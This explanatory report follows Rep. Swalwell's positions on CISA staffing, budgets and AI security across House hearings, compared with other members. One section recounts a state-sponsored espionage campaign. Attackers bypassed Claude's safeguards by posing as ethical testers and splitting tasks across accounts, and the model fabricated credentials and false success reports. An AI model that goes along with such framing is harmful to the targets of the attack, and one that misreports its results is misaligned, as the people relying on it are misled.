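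In July he said CISA had lost approximately 1,000 employees since the DOGE cuts began. According to press reports at the time, the agency had about 3,300 employees at the start of the year. The Department of Homeland Security's plan for that autumn's government shutdown listed 2,540 at the end of May, a drop of about 760. His figure was somewhat higher than that, but people continued to leave over the summer. It also matches Starks's later report that the agency had cut almost a third of its staff.

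The numbers support Swalwell's claim about the size of CISA's loss, but they don't show how many of those who left worked on AI. Cable, who knew the staff, testified at Stanford that CISA had lost "its very best". This is only weak evidence of a loss of AI staff, because he was speaking of technical talent in general. Swalwell gave no figures for the other agencies, though the NSF did dismiss 168 people in February and took about half of them back within weeks. Swalwell's claim about every purchasing and technology office in the government was too sweeping to check.

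Having fewer staff does not necessarily weaken defence. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the subcommittee in July that CISA and similar agencies had talented people but were "hardly being effective for the amount of money" they spent. He said private companies could do everything CISA's incident response teams did. The journalist Kim Zetter replied that small utilities often cannot afford those companies, so they rely on CISA. Swalwell accepted that the agency needed reforms but also wanted it fully staffed.

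His demands grew stronger as the cuts continued. In October he wrote to Gottumukkala, then the acting director, telling him to stop all efforts to cut the workforce and reinstate the employees he had dismissed or transferred (Friedman, 2025, *Rep. Swalwell, cyber leader on House Homeland*).

### Iran, Stuxnet and the unread data

Swalwell also wanted CISA to warn the public more actively. At an event on AI and cyber defence on June 26, days after the United States bombed Iran, he said the strike might provoke cyberattacks and that it should be "a shields-up moment for CISA", according to Axios' *Policymakers explain the need for strong cyber defense* (2025). The agency had run a campaign under that name after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, urging companies to prepare, but Swalwell had seen nothing like it after the strike on Iran.

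On July 22 the subcommittee held a hearing on Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that reportedly destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges. In the transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Fully Operational* (2026), Swalwell mentioned AI only in passing, saying it had made growing cyber threats "even more challenging". Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked whether malware was learning to evolve like a real virus. Zetter said she had seen only early stages of this, but that AI could make malware more autonomous and able to adapt quickly to its surroundings.

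Swalwell asked about CyberSentry, a monitoring programme. In 2023 he had hoped that AI might help CISA analyse the programme's data. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which he said he represented, study its sensor data for signs of new threats. Nathaniel Gleason, who leads the lab's work in this area, told him that the lab's agreement with CISA had expired the previous Sunday. DHS and the Energy Department had not completed a new one, and a national laboratory cannot legally work without government funding.

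Swalwell asked what this meant in practice. Gleason said the sensors were still collecting data, but the lab's analysts could no longer look at it. Swalwell suggested that an attack might be under way at that moment and they couldn't see it, and Gleason agreed. A separate agreement for work on how the failure of one infrastructure system spreads to others had expired in March.

This was Swalwell's most effective questioning of the year. He established what had stopped, when and why, and which two departments could restart it. He could also have connected it to AI by asking about Gleason's written testimony that the lab used AI to find attackers' methods nobody had seen before.

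## How far did he differ from Garbarino and Ogles?

Swalwell and Garbarino agreed on most of what CISA should do about AI. Their main difference was that Swalwell kept raising concerns about the agency's money and staff, while Garbarino asked what its programmes achieved. Swalwell's differences with Ogles are much harder to judge because Swalwell did not speak at the December 2025 hearing on AI that Ogles led.

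### Garbarino's questions in 2023

At the December 2023 hearing, Garbarino said that "at its core, AI is software", so CISA should fit it into existing work instead of starting new programmes. Swalwell praised CISA's roadmap for taking this approach. Garbarino also called Biden's executive order a first step towards building security into AI. He thought its deadlines were ambitious and promised to watch how DHS and CISA met them, but he did not ask for the order to be repealed.

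Garbarino asked more about CISA's own AI work than Swalwell did. According to Miller's transcript, Garbarino asked Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM whether the agency had the expertise and time to support red teaming of generative AI, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its flaws. Moore replied that CISA, like everyone else, was looking for more people who understood AI. She thought fixing flaws would be harder than finding them, because it requires data scientists as well as security staff. Garbarino concluded that CISA might find a weakness and not know how to fix it.

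Garbarino was also doubtful about the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA planned to copy for AI. He said his committee had asked questions about what the existing one did and "we haven't gotten them all answered". Ian Swanson of Protect AI described private meetings where companies and agencies already shared attack techniques, but he did not say how the new body should work. Swalwell raised no such doubts that day. By May 2025 Swalwell had moved closer to Garbarino on this point and also wanted clearer criteria for the collaborative.

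In one of his last questions, Garbarino asked Alex Stamos whether CISA's power to issue administrative subpoenas was enough for warning companies about AI threats. Stamos said the agency used the subpoenas mostly to find out who owned a vulnerable system. He suggested a no-blame system for reporting AI incidents, like the one NASA runs for near misses in aviation, where people can describe a mistake without being sued or losing their licence.

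Mike Ezell of Mississippi, another Republican and a former sheriff, was much further from Swalwell. He complained that Biden's order had given four departments and "countless agencies" jurisdiction over AI. He feared that regulation would let adversaries develop new capabilities first, and wanted "to keep the government out of it as much as possible". Yet he agreed with Swalwell that hackers go unpunished. He said a preacher in his home town had paid $500 on his own credit card to unlock his church's computers. Ezell objected to rules for companies but not to more help for victims.

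### The dispute over CISA's budget

In his 2023 opening statement, Swalwell urged colleagues "once again" to reject any proposal to slash CISA's budget for fiscal 2024. He did not name a proposal, but he may have meant one of the amendments to the homeland security spending bill that the House had debated that September (Congressional Record, 2023).

The bill initially offered CISA an increase rather than a cut. House appropriators, the members who write spending bills, had proposed $2.926 billion for the agency. This was $19.2 million more than the year before but only a small part of the increase it wanted, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House panel advances fiscal 2024 CISA spending proposal*. The appropriators also attached a condition about "misinformation", a subject on which many Republicans distrusted the agency.

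The final spending bill, in March 2024, cut CISA's budget slightly, to $2.8 billion. MeriTalk put the cut at more than $34 million, or a little over 1%. Some of CISA's main programmes got far less than the White House had requested. The House approved the money by 286 to 134 as part of a $1.2 trillion package of six spending bills, so the vote is a poor guide to what members thought of CISA.

The argument became more serious in 2025, when Trump proposed cutting CISA's budget by $495 million. A House appropriations subcommittee cut $135 million instead, CyberScoop reported. MeriTalk put Trump's cut at 16% and the subcommittee's at 4.6%. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Mark Amodei of Nevada, said the bill had "responsibly trimmed" CISA. Its senior Democrat, Lauren Underwood of Illinois, said the bill failed to deal with "catastrophic cybersecurity threats". The full committee approved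 it 36 to 27, according to MeriTalk.

House Republicans had therefore rejected most of Trump's proposed cut. Neither Garbarino nor Swalwell sat on the Appropriations Committee, but Swalwell argued for more money and staff. Garbarino did not mention CISA's budget in his opening statements on AI in 2023 and 2025, though that does not mean he wanted the cuts.

### Attackers or staff

By June 2025 the two had partly swapped subjects. In 2023 Swalwell had warned about deepfakes, and Garbarino had mentioned attackers only briefly. That June, Garbarino described criminals using deepfakes to impersonate someone the victim trusts and so get money or network access. In his prepared opening, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Adversaries Increasingly Weaponize AI* (2025), he also listed ransomware, "autonomous attack bots" and tampering with the data used to train AI models. Swalwell spent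 his opening on secure development and the loss of federal staff.

Garbarino said phishing had increased by nearly 1,200% since generative AI took off in late 2022. He gave no source, and the figure does not show that AI caused the rise, because phishing can grow for other reasons and a count of fraudulent emails does not show which ones a model wrote. His broader point, that AI makes such fraud cheaper and more convincing, does not depend on the number.

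Garbarino and Swalwell also responded differently to the shortage of security workers. Garbarino hoped AI would take over some of the work, while Swalwell warned that AI itself needed skilled staff. Both can be right, since a tool that sorts alerts saves an analyst's time, but somebody still has to choose it and notice when it fails. In practice, Swalwell's argument led him to criticise the administration's job cuts, whereas Garbarino could recommend more AI without criticising a president of his own party.

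They hardly differed on secure development itself. Garbarino said AI would keep the country ahead of its adversaries "as long as we build and use it securely", and Swalwell argued the same morning that security did not have to slow innovation.

### The espionage case

Ogles held his hearing on December 17, 2025, jointly with the committee's oversight subcommittee. It focused mainly on a spying campaign that Anthropic had disclosed the month before. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of its models, explained the campaign in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

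Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. A human operator gave Claude a target, and Claude surveyed the target's network, often working on several targets at once. It then used ordinary security software, much of it free, to search for weaknesses. When it found one, it tried to break in, find valuable information and sort it by intelligence value. It then wrote a report for the operator. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

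To get around Claude's safeguards, the attackers first told the model it was doing ethical security tests. They also split the work among many accounts, so that each task looked harmless by itself, and hid where their traffic came from. Anthropic noticed within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. It blamed China partly because the operators kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays.

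Graham estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, and that one person using it had matched a team of ten. These were Anthropic's preliminary figures, and they measure the share of tasks, not of judgement. People still decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Claude also invented passwords and reported successes that had not happened, so the operators had to check its work. Claude used no new methods of attack. The case is good evidence that AI had made spying cheaper and faster, but weaker evidence that it could run a campaign unaided.

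Members of both parties made the case sound more focused on the United States than it was. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called it an attack "against our country", and Ogles called it an attempt to undermine the United States. In his written testimony, Graham described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of the companies may have been American, but he did not say how many.

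### The hearing under Ogles

Ogles sounded much like Swalwell. In his opening he said Congress should ensure that security kept pace with AI adoption and that agencies dealt with risks before serious harm occurred. "This is not about slowing innovation," he added. Swalwell had made nearly the same argument in June. At the end Ogles said he would like to think AI security was nonpartisan. He proposed an outside working group that would report to members of both parties, and told the witnesses to bring problems to him or to the ranking member.

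The Democrats who spoke were less conciliatory. Shri Thanedar of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee, attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China and suggested that the president was rewarding a donor. Magaziner asked whether anyone in the room would defend the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips so soon after the espionage campaign, and nobody did.

Graham made the best argument against the sale. The Chinese group had used an American model because it was among the best available, so Anthropic could see the attack and stop it. If Chinese companies had enough chips to train models as good, the next group could use those, and no American company would be watching. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and had an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound, though limited. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired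 the oversight subcommittee, thought attackers would find other ways to get the technology whatever American companies did. Ogles said only that the chips were a reason to pause and consider what to share, and that a public hearing was probably the wrong place to discuss it.

LaMonica McIver of New Jersey criticised a new executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but the federal government can challenge one in court. She asked Michael Coates, a security investor and former security chief at Twitter, about the risks of leaving AI unregulated. Coates wanted clear rules and openness from developers, but said differing state requirements could hinder cybersecurity.

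The official record lists Swalwell as present, which may mean that he was there for only part of the morning. It contains no opening statement from him, spoken or written, and no questions during or after the hearing. Both Republican chairs gave opening statements, but Thanedar was the only ranking member who did. Swalwell had announced his campaign for governor four weeks earlier, though nothing in the record connects that with his silence. His colleagues attacked the chip sale and the state-law order, but his attendance does not show that he agreed with them.

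Swalwell and Ogles also had no exchange that could show where they disagreed. The closest link to Swalwell's earlier work is a written statement by Bennie Thompson, who complained about the staff losses at CISA and said that during the autumn shutdown the administration had tried, illegally in his view, to dismiss the staff who work with private companies.

The questions about DHS's role in the espionage case came from two Republicans. Dale Strong of Alabama asked what DHS and CISA could see when someone misused an AI tool, and Graham said he was not familiar with the details. Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of DHS had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. Others at the company may have known, but the members left without learning whether CISA had played any part in the response.

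### Renewing the 2015 information-sharing law

That gap is one reason both parties wanted to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data about cyber threats with each other and the government. Without it, a company that has just found an intruder has more reason to follow its lawyers' advice and keep quiet.

In December 2025, Thanedar asked for a ten-year extension of the law, which was due to expire on January 30. He argued that attacks using AI were faster and harder to detect, so warnings had to travel faster too. Coates agreed that renewal was critical. He said defenders already understood the basics, but attackers kept changing their methods, so companies needed to tell each other what they had found. Royal Hansen of Google also supported renewal and wanted more sharing within industries such as health care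 and energy.

Congress had still not settled the matter a year later. Starks reported in November 2026 that the law would expire on December 11 unless Congress acted. Members of both parties and industry supported renewal. The main opponent was a Republican, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. Supporters hoped to overcome his opposition by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill or a spending bill.

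### The debate after Swalwell

The subcommittee's disagreement about AI became clearer after Ramirez replaced Swalwell. On June 4, 2026, it held a hearing on the newest AI models, some of which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own. Two days earlier, Trump had signed an order that set up classified tests of such models and a voluntary arrangement for the government to see them early.

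Ogles supported the order. In his opening statement (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he promised to watch how CISA turned early access into practical help for infrastructure owners. His other main concern was China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were cheap and good enough for most businesses. He feared the world would come to depend on them, and he wanted American alternatives. He also said Secure by Design mattered more than ever because AI was writing code faster than people could review it.

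In *Hearing Statement of Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee Ranking Member Delia Ramirez*, Ramirez (2026) said AI was advancing with "nearly no standards, rules, or regulations". She wanted Congress to make companies prove their systems safe before releasing them, with real penalties and "no voluntary pledges". She said Congress should leave state laws alone until it did so. Much of her statement was about surveillance, including DHS's use of facial recognition on immigrants in her district. Swalwell's main statements on AI did not cover this subject.

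Ramirez was further from Swalwell on regulation than Swalwell had been from Garbarino. Swalwell had relied on voluntary guidance and warned against slowing deployment unnecessarily. Ramirez told the witnesses she did not want to hear that protecting people would make the country less competitive. Swalwell's statements from 2023 and 2025 on whether to compel companies are closer to Ogles's position than to hers. But AI models had become much better at hacking by June 2026, so he might have changed his mind.

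In Hendrix's transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), Ogles asked how to regulate AI to protect the public without falling behind China, so he did not reject regulation outright. Sandra Joyce of Google said AI was too important to leave unregulated or to regulate badly, which left open what the rules should be.

Ramirez asked who would be responsible if an AI system guarding a city's water supply mistook a healthy computer for an infected one and shut it down, cutting off the water. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said he did not know. He also could not say what a town with little money could do about it.

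Jack Cable, the former CISA official who had testified at Stanford, raised a problem with Ogles's plan. He said Anthropic had used its Mythos model to find and disclose 1,500 flaws, but software makers had fixed only 6% of them. Early access to such a model will not help a small water company much if nobody fixes the flaws it finds. Cable thought many of these operators had basic weaknesses they could fix without the newest AI.

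After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Thompson, who was in line to chair the full committee again, described his plans to Starks. He wanted CISA to hire faster and have the expertise to help against AI-enabled attacks. He also planned to extend the cybersecurity grants for states and towns, give water systems more help, and equip CISA to support secure AI development. These plans were much closer to Swalwell's priorities than to Ramirez's demand for binding rules.
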